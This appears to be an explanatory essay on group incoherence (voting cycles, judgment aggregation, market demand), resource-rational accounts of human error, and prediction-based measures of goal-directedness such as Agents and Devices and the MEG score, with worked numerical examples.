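| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
| Cara | Pool | Park | Library |

Alice, Ben and Cara vote as a committee. Alice and Cara prefer the park to the library, Alice and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cara prefer the pool to the park. Each of these preferences wins its vote 2–1, so the committee's preferences form a cycle, and no utility function fits them.

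Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If the committee first chooses between the park and the library and then compares the winner with the pool, it will build the pool. If it starts with the library and the pool, it will build the park. Such cycles needn't be common. If each of three voters is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time.

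The committee could avoid cycles by giving each project a utility for each member and adding up the utilities. If everyone's best project gets 3, the next 2 and the worst 1, each project totals 6 and the committee is indifferent. Doubling all of Alice's utilities wouldn't change what she would choose alone, but it would make the committee choose the park, which would get 9 to the library's 8 and the pool's 7. The committee would be coherent, but its members would have to agree on how much each person's preferences count.

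A similar problem arises with beliefs. Suppose three judges must decide whether a man owes damages for breaking a contract. He owes damages only if the contract was valid and he broke it.

| | Valid? | Broken? | Owes damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge on a court can be consistent while the majority holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he owes nothing. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. No method can guarantee consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it allows members to hold any consistent views, counts everyone equally, and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

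The court could vote only on whether the contract was valid and whether he broke it, and then derive the verdict from those votes. It would then order him to pay, although two of the three judges think he owes nothing. *Rationality, reasoning and group agency* (2010) argues that groups generally have to reason in some such way to stay rational.

In *Why Change the Subject?*, Szigeti agrees that we can judge a group's attitudes by standards of rationality, but doesn't think this makes the group a thinker in its own right. He thinks groups become irrational because even rational people can fail to work out how their attitudes will combine with other people's. He seems right about who does the thinking, since a judge has to notice the contradiction and propose a remedy. But the remedy also makes the court easier to predict as a single agent. Once the court reasons from its own findings, we can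 expect it to award damages if it has found a valid contract and a breach, without asking what each judge thinks about the damages.

### Sensible shoppers and a contradictory market

Becker showed that irrational buyers can add up to a rational market, but a market can also be irrational when every buyer in it is rational. Suppose a baker owns 100 loaves and always wants equal numbers of loaves and bottles of wine. A winemaker owns 100 bottles, wants 30 loaves, and wants to spend everything else on wine. Wine costs a dollar a bottle.

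If bread also costs a dollar, the baker's stock is worth $100 and he wants 50 of each. The winemaker wants 30 loaves and 70 bottles. Together they want 80 loaves and 120 bottles. If bread costs three dollars, the baker's stock is worth $300 and he wants 75 of each. The winemaker still wants 30 loaves, which leaves her with enough for 10 bottles. Together they now want 105 loaves and 85 bottles, so the higher price has increased the demand for bread. There are only 100 loaves, and the shortage would tend to push the price even higher.

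No single coherent shopper would make both of these choices. At the lower price, the pair chose the first basket, though the second would have cost $190 of their $200. At the higher price, they chose the second basket, though the first would have cost $360 of their $400.

In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that examples like this aren't rare accidents. If every consumer maximizes a well-behaved utility function, the market's total demand will change without jumps as prices change. Doubling every price will leave it the same, because only relative prices matter. And the total value of what people want to buy will equal the total value of what they want to sell. But as long as there are at least as many consumers as goods and no price is too close to zero, demand can respond to prices in any way that meets these conditions. In particular,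 people may want more of a good when its price rises, and more than one set of prices may balance supply and demand.

### Where order comes from and how it gets lost

Becker's buyers produce an orderly average because their mistakes are independent and cancel out. If all 10,000 copied the first person in the queue, the average would be as erratic as that person's choices. Ants do copy one another, so a colony needs selection as well as averaging. Better nests attract recruits faster, and the colony moves to the one that fills up first. In Gode and Sunder's market, the ban on trading at a loss works similarly by ruling out the worst trades.

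The committee and the village are incoherent because different members count for more in different choices. Alice and Cara decide between the park and the library, but Ben and Cara decide between the pool and the park. When the price of bread rises, the baker gets richer and his tastes influence the total more. If each member's utilities had the same weight in every choice, the group would maximize their weighted sum and its choices would be consistent.

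This also explains why Becker's crowd chooses consistently. Each of his buyers has $100 whatever the prices are. If prices determined how much money they had, and owners of different goods had different tastes on average, the crowd could make inconsistent choices, as the baker and winemaker do.

### Does a coherent crowd want anything?

An ant colony, a market or a group of AI agents needs more than coherence to have a goal, as Dennett's lectern example showed. The colony meets that standard fairly well. The short description "it wants a dark nest with a small entrance" lets us predict where a colony will go without following a hundred ants, even among nests the colony has never seen. Colonies also learn which features are useful, and later give more weight to a feature if it was the only one that distinguished the nests available to them. The goal is still a rough description, since colonies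 get about a fifth of the easiest choices wrong.

Becker's buyers are a harder case because one coherent buyer matches their averages exactly, while the colony's imaginary counterpart matches the colony much less closely. If fitting a utility function were enough to have a goal, the crowd would have a better claim to one than the colony. Some economists have used results like Becker's to defend their theory, arguing that it doesn't matter whether people maximize anything as long as markets behave as if they did. Moscati and Tubaro consider this defense weak in several ways and think it has led to badly designed experiments. If random buyers and careful ones produce the same average demand, that demand isn't evidence that anyone is maximizing.

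We can tell the two explanations apart by changing something other than the price or the budget. Suppose coffee and tea both cost a dollar, but the shops limit everyone to 30 packets of coffee. Someone who wanted to maximize the product of the two amounts would buy all 30, since that is the closest she could get to an even split. Buyers who chose at random from the combinations still allowed would average only 15. The attributed goal predicts the average correctly in the situations used to find it, but is off by a factor of two in this new one. The explanation that buyers choose at random from what they can afford and are allowed to buy is right in both.

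An economist who only needs to forecast how average sales respond to prices can still safely use the utility function. The regularity in those sales is a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, but "half the money goes on each good" describes it just as briefly without referring to a goal. Both descriptions fail when the shops start rationing, so attributing a goal to the crowd adds no predictive power, just as attributing to a lectern a wish to stay where it is adds none.

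## Can a system be rational overall while its procedure takes shortcuts?

Becker's random buyers resembled one sensible shopper, although none of them was trying to get anything. Conversely, a person or a machine can pursue a goal about as well as its time and memory allow and still make contradictory choices, because it relies on a quick procedure that makes mistakes. Psychologists call this resource rationality. If it is common, a cycle of choices is only weak evidence that a system has no goal.

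### From ideal solutions to affordable ones

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson set out a method called rational analysis. According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, he proposed thinking of the mind's abilities as optimal solutions to problems of adaptation. A researcher using this method starts with what an ability is for and studies how it works later.

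*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) lists six steps. The researcher specifies the goal, describes the environment to which the mind has adapted, assumes as little as possible about the limits on computation, works out the best behavior, compares it with experimental results, and starts again if the two disagree.

Anderson and his colleagues applied the method to memory. A good memory should make it easiest to recall what a person is most likely to need, which depends on how often, how recently and in what pattern she has needed it before. A model built on this idea correctly predicted how the frequency, recency and spacing of practice affect the speed and accuracy of recall. On this view, forgetting a phone number you last dialed ten years ago is a sign that your memory is working well.

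Rational analysis belongs to Marr's computational level, because it concerns what the mind achieves and leaves the procedure open. It works less well when the ideal solution is far too hard to compute. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that it is often rational to take the first option that is good enough. From the late 1980s, AI researchers such as Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell developed a more exact idea, bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Every machine can meet this standard in principle, which isn't true of a standard that ignores the machine's limits.

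Lieder and Griffiths combined bounded optimality with Anderson's method. They define the value of a procedure *h* as

value(*h*) = E[utility of the result of *h*] − E[cost of running *h*]

where E means the average over the situations the system may face. The best procedure is the one with the highest value among those the system can run. The cost is mostly an opportunity cost, since time and attention spent on one decision are not available for the next. Suppose a diner can read a long menu for ten minutes and find a dish worth 10 points to her, or spend one minute finding a dish worth 8. If a minute of her time is worth half a point, the thorough search has a value of 10 − 5 = 5 and the quick one a value of 8 − 0.5 = 7.5.

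The restriction to procedures that the system can run matters because a way of memorizing lists that is ideal for someone who can hold seven items in mind may work very badly for someone who can hold only four.

The diner doesn't have to work out these values herself, which would be harder than choosing lunch. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have usually found a good procedure already, and that she just follows it. But *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* contains a proof that the problem this leaves to evolution is also intractable, meaning that the calculation becomes unmanageable as the problem gets bigger. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that people use the best possible procedures, but less serious for the claim that they use fairly good ones. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect perfection, because evolution and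 learning have limits too.

Their own method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a set of procedures that the mind could use to approximate this solution, along with what each costs and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
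5. Revise the description of the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The third step gives an explicit procedure, so the method reaches Marr's algorithmic level, whereas rational analysis usually stops at the computational level. Researchers have used the method to study many abilities, most recently reading (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*).

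### How long to think about a choice

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how much thought a simple decision deserves. One of their examples is a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. She knows a lot about the traffic in her city, but she can't look up the probability that the tunnel is quicker. She can only imagine possible states of the traffic, one at a time, each drawn at random according to her beliefs, and see which route is quicker. Each imagined state is a sample. If she takes several, she chooses the route that was quicker in most of them.

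Suppose her beliefs are accurate and imply that the tunnel is quicker with probability 0.7. If she could calculate this, she would always take the tunnel and be right 70% of the time. If she instead decides from one sample, she takes the tunnel 70% of the time and the bridge 30% of the time, so she is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

With three samples, she takes the tunnel if it wins at least two of them, which has probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. She is then right with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.61. An even number of samples is wasteful if she breaks ties by tossing a coin, because two samples are then no better than one.

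Now suppose she makes many choices like this in a limited time, scoring one point when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, and wants as many points as possible. The best number of samples depends on how long it takes to act on a choice. The last two columns of the table give her average score in the time it would take to draw 10,000 samples.

| Samples | Right | Takes the bridge | Points if acting takes as long as 10 samples | Points if acting takes as long as 100 samples |
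|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tosses a coin) | 50% | 50% | 500 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 30% | **527** | 57.4 |
| 3 | 61% | 22% | 472 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 63% | 16% | 423 | 60.5 |
| 7 | 65% | 13% | 382 | **60.7** |
| 9 | 66% | 10% | 348 | 60.6 |

If acting takes as long as 10 samples, she should take just one sample, because a second and third would make her right slightly more often but leave time for fewer choices. If acting takes as long as 100 samples, a few more hardly slow her down, and seven are best. If sampling takes as long as acting, she shouldn't sample at all, because even if one sample always gave the right answer, taking it would halve the number of choices she could make.

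The best number of samples also depends on the penalty for a wrong choice. If a wrong choice lost a point, five samples would be best even when acting takes only as long as drawing ten samples.

Vul and colleagues got similar results for a decision maker who doesn't know how lopsided each choice is. When the loss from a wrong answer equals the gain from a right one, and every probability is equally likely, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They also considered procedures that can stop early, for example when the first three samples out of five agree. The best of these used about as many samples on average as the best procedures that fix the number in advance.

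### Contradictory choices from the best procedure

A driver who takes one sample each time will take the tunnel on some days and the bridge on others, although her beliefs and her goal haven't changed. If she faces the same choice twice, she has a 42% chance of choosing differently the second time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With seven samples, this falls to 22%. An observer who knew nothing about her procedure might think that her goal kept changing.

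Her choices can also form cycles. Suppose there is also a ferry, and her beliefs favor the tunnel over the bridge, the bridge over the ferry and the tunnel over the ferry, each with probability 0.7. If she compares each pair once, using one new sample per comparison, her three choices will form a cycle 21% of the time. With seven samples per comparison, they will form a cycle 11% of the time. But if acting takes as long as drawing 10 samples, she would score fewer points with the more consistent procedure. She is pursuing her goal as well as she can, even though no utility function over the three routes fits all her choices.

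Her goal is still coherent, because she always wants the quicker route. The contradictions appear when we treat each route she picks as an exact record of her preferences.

Penalizing a decision maker for using information also leads to a similar result. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes models in which agents weigh expected utility against, for instance, a penalty for departing from a default way of acting. The best policy in these models involves some randomness. Suppose the driver's default is to toss a coin, and she loses one point for each bit by which her choices depart from it. Always taking the quicker route, worth one point, would depart by one bit and leave her with nothing. Tossing a coin would earn half a point on average, with no penalty. Her best policy is to take the quicker route two times out of three, which leaves her with about 0.58 points. If the penalty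 were half as large, she should take it four times out of five.

Some shortcuts produce errors in a consistent direction. People who estimate a number by adjusting an initial guess tend to end up too close to the guess, which psychologists call anchoring. Lieder and Griffiths report that many cases fit the idea that people stop adjusting when another step is no longer worth the time. Suppose someone's first guess is 32 too high and each adjustment halves the error. She loses one point for each unit of error and three points for each adjustment. The first three adjustments are worth making because they reduce the error by 16, 8 and 4. The fourth would reduce it by only 2, so she should stop with an estimate that is still 4 too high. If she lost five points for each adjustment, she should stop after two, with an error of 8. Her estimates will always be biased toward the first guess, and the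 bias will grow as time becomes more valuable.

### Do people work this way?

Vul and colleagues discuss an experiment in which participants studied examples of two categories, A and B, and then classified new items. Noah Goodman and others had compared their answers with those of an ideal learner that considers every possible rule for telling A from B, assigns each rule a probability based on the examples, and averages the rules' classifications, weighted by those probabilities. The share of participants who put each item in category A almost perfectly matched the ideal learner's probability that the item belonged there.

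Goodman and colleagues examined how each of more than 100 people classified seven test items. The ideal learner predicted these individual patterns poorly, even when it allowed for some random mistakes. The patterns made more sense if each person had picked one or a few rules and applied them to all the items. More people picked the more probable rules, which is why the participants looked ideal as a group.

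Suppose only two rules fit the examples, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that they disagree about three test items. If each person picks one rule and uses it for all three items, 60% of people will follow the first rule throughout and 40% will follow the second. If people instead make a separate random choice for each item, the group averages will be the same, but only 28% of people will follow a single rule throughout (0.6³ + 0.4³). Distinguishing these explanations therefore requires looking at each person's pattern of answers.

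This is good evidence that people rely on very few samples. It doesn't show that they use the right number, because the analysis didn't vary the time or effort that thinking takes. Studies in which people bet repeatedly on which of two options will pay out come closer to testing that. People tend to choose each option about as often as it pays out, as the one-sample driver does, but Lieder and Griffiths note that they move toward always choosing the better option when more money is at stake. We should expect this if people think harder when the choice matters more.

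Researchers can also study the value of thinking in chess, where players have limited time and a chess program can estimate how much better one move is than another. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* uses a large collection of online games and reports that players' move times reflect the benefit of thinking, their uncertainty about that benefit, and the downside of using up time.

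A computer search for good procedures found a strategy that nobody had described before. In the task, participants chose between several bets whose payoffs depended on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew how likely each color was, but they had to click on a payoff to see it. When the stakes are low and one color is very likely, the search found that it is best to look only at the payoffs for that color, one bet at a time, and take the first bet whose payoff is high enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use this strategy for just the kind of problem where it is best.

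But people aren't always this good. In a study of planning, they achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, and their planning agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. When people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather more information than would earn them the most reward per minute.

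### Can any mistake be excused?

Someone who wants to defend a system's rationality can always look for a constraint, such as limited time, that would justify its mistakes. If the driver's beliefs give the tunnel a probability of 0.7, one sample is best when acting takes between about 6 and 34 times as long as sampling. Three are best up to about 55 times, five up to about 81, and seven up to about 112. An observer can therefore call her rational whether she uses three samples or seven, by assuming that acting takes 40 times as long as sampling in the first case and 100 times in the second.

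Several critics made this point in commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that the method does not limit what counts as a constraint, so it could lead to "just-so" stories. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that in the extreme the claim is meaningless, because a brain's structure always limits it to doing whatever it does. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford pointed out that researchers already measure costs in very different ways, including by the amount of information a representation holds and by the activity of neurons.

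Lieder and Griffiths accept that careless use of the method could produce bad models. They say researchers should measure limits independently where they can, such as how fast people process information or how much they can hold in memory. Where researchers have to estimate a limit from the behavior itself, they should judge the model by whether it predicts things it wasn't designed to explain. So an observer who infers from the driver's behavior that acting takes 40 times as long as sampling must then time her, or check whether this figure predicts her mistakes on a different choice. For instance, if she believes one of two routes is quicker with probability 0.9, three samples should lead her to choose the other about 3% of the time.

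Lieder and Griffiths also admit that these limits are hard to measure and that researchers often have to estimate them by fitting models to behavior. That makes the account hard to refute in practice. Bates and colleagues would allow only one kind of limit, on how much information a system can store or transmit. This would leave researchers less room to invent limits, but Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits, such as time, really are different from limits on information.

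Anyone free to assume any past environment can justify almost any failure, as can anyone free to assume any cost. Davis and Marcus mention parachutists who forget to pull their ripcords, and people who die taking selfies. Lieder and Griffiths answer that a good procedure has to do well on average, so individual mistakes don't refute it, and that our memory may be adapted to the conditions in which humans evolved. Both points are reasonable, but a claim about the past environment should meet the same standard as a claim about the cost, so it needs evidence of what that environment was like.

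Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, points out that a researcher can assume people make the best use of their resources, as a way to come up with hypotheses, without claiming that they really do. Rahnev thinks that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slide from the assumption to the claim. In their reply, they say they intended only the method, and that its successes show only that the assumption is useful. But in the original article they suggested redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality, and anyone who judges people by that standard needs to know what resources their thinking really uses.

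### What counts for and against

The best evidence for the account is a change in someone's mistakes after a change in how long acting takes compared with sampling. If acting on a choice goes from taking 10 times as long as sampling to taking 100 times as long, the driver should switch from one sample to seven. She would then take the bridge 13% of the time instead of 30%, a difference that would be easy to notice over a hundred trips. Someone who takes the bridge 13% of the time because she misreads the road signs will keep doing so however long acting or sampling takes.

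Small departures from the best procedure are weak evidence about whether a system is rational overall. When acting takes as long as drawing 100 samples, the driver scores 60.5 points with five samples and 60.7 with seven, a difference of about 0.4%. Lieder and Griffiths note that when many procedures do almost equally well, there is little pressure to adopt the best one.

Mistakes that stay the same when thinking takes little effort and a lot is at stake are evidence against the account. It would also count against a system if it could run another procedure that takes less computation and is more accurate. An extreme example would be a driver who imagined three cases and then took the route that did worse in most of them. She would do worse than if she had tossed a coin, which takes less effort, so the effort of sampling can't justify her procedure.

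In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues argue that people sometimes make mistakes of this kind. In one experiment, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news article saying that archeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted he wasn't. Those who rejected the article didn't change their belief. Those who accepted it believed even more strongly that he was the Son of God. Limited time and memory might explain why people change their beliefs too little in response to evidence, but it is harder to see how they could explain a change in the wrong direction.

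Their other example is a weight illusion. Participants lifted a box weighing 250 grams, then lifted it together with two others weighing 30 grams each, and said the first box felt heavier by itself. Lieder and Griffiths replied with a simple model in which people estimate volume and density from imperfect observations, lean toward typical values, and multiply the two. The model reproduces the illusion. By their own standard it should also predict other illusions, but they don't test this in their reply. For the experiment about Jesus, they point to existing rational explanations of why people's beliefs become more extreme. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that such explanations assume people distrust the source, whereas these participants believed the article.

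### Whether the goal still earns its place

Describing the driver's procedure can improve on describing her goal. Suppose she makes 1,000 choices in which the tunnel is quicker with probability 0.7, and 1,000 in which it is quicker with probability 0.9, taking one sample each time. She will take the bridge about 300 times in the first group and 100 times in the second. An observer who knows only that she wants the quicker route and takes the bridge about a fifth of the time needs about 1,440 bits to record all her choices. An observer who knows that she takes one sample can expect her to take the bridge more often in the first group, and needs about 1,350. This saves more bits than it takes to add "takes one sample" to the description.

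Her goal, together with how long thinking and acting take and how bad a mistake would be, predicts that she will take seven samples when acting takes longer and think harder when a mistake would be worse. The rule that she takes each route as often as her beliefs favor it predicts neither change, though it is just as short and makes the same predictions as long as those conditions stay the same. If she doesn't adapt in this way, the rule is all we need, and the goal adds as little as it did for Dennett's lectern.

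The same reasoning applies to language models, which normally pick each token at random according to probabilities they have calculated and so can give different answers to the same question. A user can ask seven times and take the most common answer, much like the driver's procedure. More samples would make the answer more consistent, but they wouldn't correct a false belief. Even with unlimited samples, the driver is right only 70% of the time, and if her beliefs wrongly favored the bridge, more samples would make her wrong more often.

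A language model's use of resources is much easier to measure than a brain's, because engineers can count the tokens it produces and the time and electricity it uses. But these measurements don't show that the model's procedure is adapted to save those resources. If its training never penalized long answers, we have no reason to explain a short, poor answer as a way of saving computation. A standard model also does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy or hard, so producing a worse token doesn't save any. The model's size may still explain a mistake, since a fixed number of weights has to serve every task. But the mistake would be resource-rational only if no other weights in a network of the same size would do better overall, and nobody knows how to check this for a large model.

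Models that write out their reasoning before answering can vary its length. An experimenter can test them in the same way as the driver, by raising the penalty for each token or each mistake and checking whether the length of the reasoning and the number of errors change as one would predict from the attributed goal.

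## How can goal-directedness be measured by prediction?

The driver who imagines one state of the traffic before each trip makes contradictory choices, but we can predict them better than chance if we know she wants the quicker route. We can calculate how much better, and several researchers have used calculations like this to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a measure of how goal-directed a system is.

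### Agents and devices

One early attempt came from ethics. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) wanted to define what it would mean to satisfy everyone's preferences in a purely physical world. He used cellular automata, grids like Conway's Game of Life, because nothing in them is labeled as an agent. Any group of cells might have preferences, so he needed a rule for inferring them.

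His rule was Bayes' theorem. If *s* is a group of cells and *u* is a utility function it might have, then

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*)

P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize *u* would have picked this arrangement of cells, so it relies on Dennett's assumption of rationality. P(*u*) is how plausible the goal is to begin with, and Oesterheld suggested making complicated goals less plausible. P(*s*) is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect how they compare. If two goals are equally plausible to begin with, and a rational chooser would pick the arrangement with probability 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in 1,000 for the second, the first is ten times as probable. The rule also counts against goals that almost any arrangement would serve. For example, disorder increases around nearly every object, so someone who wanted disorder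 could have picked any of countless arrangements and was very unlikely to pick this one.

Oesterheld said that his method wasn't ready to use. He left the probabilities open, partly because philosophers disagree about what a rational choice is.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) made the calculation small enough to run in *Agents and Devices*. They compared two descriptions of an object moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A *device* looks up its next move in a table, based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, but makes mistakes at some unknown rate.

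They calculated the probability of the object's path under each description, averaging over all the tables for a device and over all the goals and error rates for an agent. Suppose an object makes 20 moves, and each is the only best move toward the red balloon. Averaged over every error rate from 0 to 1, the probability of 20 moves without a mistake is 1/21. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so the path has a probability of about 1/84 and takes about 6.4 bits to describe. Listing the 20 moves would take 40 bits. They then used Bayes' theorem to find the probability that the object was an agent, assuming that agents and devices were equally likely at the outset.

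Their results, converted here into bits, were as follows.

| What the object did | Bits if a device | Bits if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Changed its target on the way | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

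The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes the object that followed walls better than any of the four goals does, even though the object might seem to want to avoid walls. The object that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed still counted as an agent, because it was unlikely to reach the blue balloon by accident.

The object that changed its target counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues gave agents a small chance of switching goals at each step. Without that allowance, the agent description would have taken 133 bits and the object would have counted as a device.

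The random object shows a weakness in the method. Listing 100 moves in four directions takes 200 bits, and both descriptions took more than that. But the method allows only two answers, so it still gave a 92% probability that the object was a device.

The answer also depends on which devices the observer considers. If any computer program can be a device, some devices plan ahead as agents do, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing programs that take a long time to run. Since this penalty would not apply to their agents' planning, almost everything might then look like an agent, so they would also have to penalize agents more heavily for complicated goals. They accepted that the result depends on the observer.

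### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to score a system's goal-directedness instead of choosing between two descriptions of the system. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance we can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of skill.

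In their main example, a mouse sees cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The calculation begins with a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. The model here has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The first influences the other two, and the second influences the third. The observer then picks out the mouse's move as a decision and proposes a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The utility function is a hypothesis about the mouse, so it isn't part of the original diagram.

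Next, the observer works out what the hypothesis predicts. A mouse that wants cheese may not get it every time, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could have. Many policies can reach the same level. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always finding it on the left and finding it 60% of the time on the right. For each level, they choose the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. Choosing this policy assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. At the 80% level, the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on.

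These least-committal policies follow a formula. When there is a single decision, the probability of each move is proportional to exp(β × the average utility of that move). Our mouse therefore goes toward the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β is called the rationality parameter. When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the cheese. If β is log 2, the formula gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour exactly.

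The score is then

MEG = max over *m* of the average of [log *m*(move) − log(1/*n*)]

where *m* is one of the least-committal policies, *n* is the number of possible moves, and the average is over what the system really does. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms for each. For the mouse, the average of log *m* is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

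Dividing by 0.69 converts the score into bits, so 0.19 becomes about 0.28 bits per choice. Recording 1,000 of the mouse's choices would take 1,000 bits if we knew nothing about it, and about 720 if we knew its goal and skill. MEG is therefore the saving in description length before we subtract the bits needed to state the goal.

A mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right, also scores 0.19. We could predict its behaviour better if we knew it did worse on the right, but that difference is a habit, and MEG measures only how well the goal predicts behaviour.

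Subtracting the score for guessing matters because a prediction that is right half the time is no better than chance when there are two options, but much better when there are 32. The subtraction also gives an object moving at random a score of 0. However, beating chance is easy, and even Dennett's lectern would get the maximum score for the goal of staying where it is. Orseau and colleagues could have caught this because they compared every agent with a device. Someone using MEG has to make that comparison separately.

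### Four things the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues proved that changing the scale of the utility function doesn't change the score. If cheese is worth 2 instead of 1 and missing it is worth −2 instead of −1, the best β is half as large and the predictions are the same. In an older method, from the computer scientist Brian Ziebart, the scale does affect the score if we plug in a utility function without adjusting β. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities improves its average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse looks more goal-directed only because the observer wrote down bigger numbers.

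The measure also allows a negative scale, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They mention that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

The score ranges from 0 to the sum of log *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. It reaches the maximum when the system always makes the uniquely best move. Because the maximum depends on the number of decisions and options, scores for different tasks are hard to compare. A score of 2 is nearly perfect for three choices between two options, where the maximum is 2.08, but tiny for 100 choices among four options, where the maximum is about 139. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed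 and not purely random, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect it.

A system scores 0 for goals about things it can't affect. A mouse can't move the moon whatever policy it follows, so the least-committal policy for a goal about the moon is to move at random. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that what we take the world to contain affects whether we would call a mouse that collects black holes goal-directed.

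The last result is that a means to a goal can look like a goal itself. Suppose that pressing a lever gives the mouse cheese nine times out of ten, whatever else is going on. If cheese is worth 1, we can instead assign 0.9 to pressing the lever and 0 to leaving it alone, and every policy will earn the same on average. The least-committal policies for cheese are therefore also least-committal policies for the lever, so the mouse must score at least as high for wanting the lever pressed as for wanting cheese. For the same reason, if a system affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, we can look for evidence of its goals for next week in what it does about tomorrow.

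The theorem applies only if the mouse affects the result entirely through the lever and nothing else the mouse knows about affects the result. Suppose a light is on half the time, the lever works only when the light is on, and the mouse presses it only then. The mouse scores 0.35 for wanting cheese, because that goal predicts its choices perfectly when the light is on and no better than chance when it is off. It scores 0 for wanting the lever pressed, because it presses the lever exactly half the time.

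### Finding the right level of skill

Tasks with many steps need a longer calculation, because the value of a move depends on what the system will do afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues adapted a procedure of Ziebart's:

1. Start with any value of β.
2. Work backward from the last decision, calculating how good each move is on the assumption that later moves will follow the same formula. This includes a bonus for leaving several good options open, which makes the resulting policy as random as possible for its level of success.
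3. Use the exponential formula to turn these values into probabilities.
4. Compare the average utility this policy would earn with what the real system earns. If the real system earns more, raise β, and if it earns less, lower it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two match, then calculate the score.

The mouse earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. At β = 0 the model earns nothing, so we raise β by the difference, to 0.6. The model then earns 0.54, so we raise β to 0.66. Repeating this step brings β to log 2, or about 0.69. The accuracy of the predictions has a single peak as β varies, so the procedure can't settle on the wrong value.

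When a system's utility function is unknown, as it often is, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any utility function in some class can achieve. In their second procedure, a neural network represents the utility function, and each round adjusts both the network and β. This search may get stuck on a utility function that isn't the best one, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score. The score can also overstate goal-directedness, because a flexible utility function fitted to a small sample of behavior will match some of the sample's chance features, and the score includes no penalty for the function's complexity.

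### A grid with a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both procedures in CliffWorld, a grid four squares high and ten wide. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but most of the top row between them is a cliff. Three times out of ten, wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gets 10 points in a goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses one point anywhere else.

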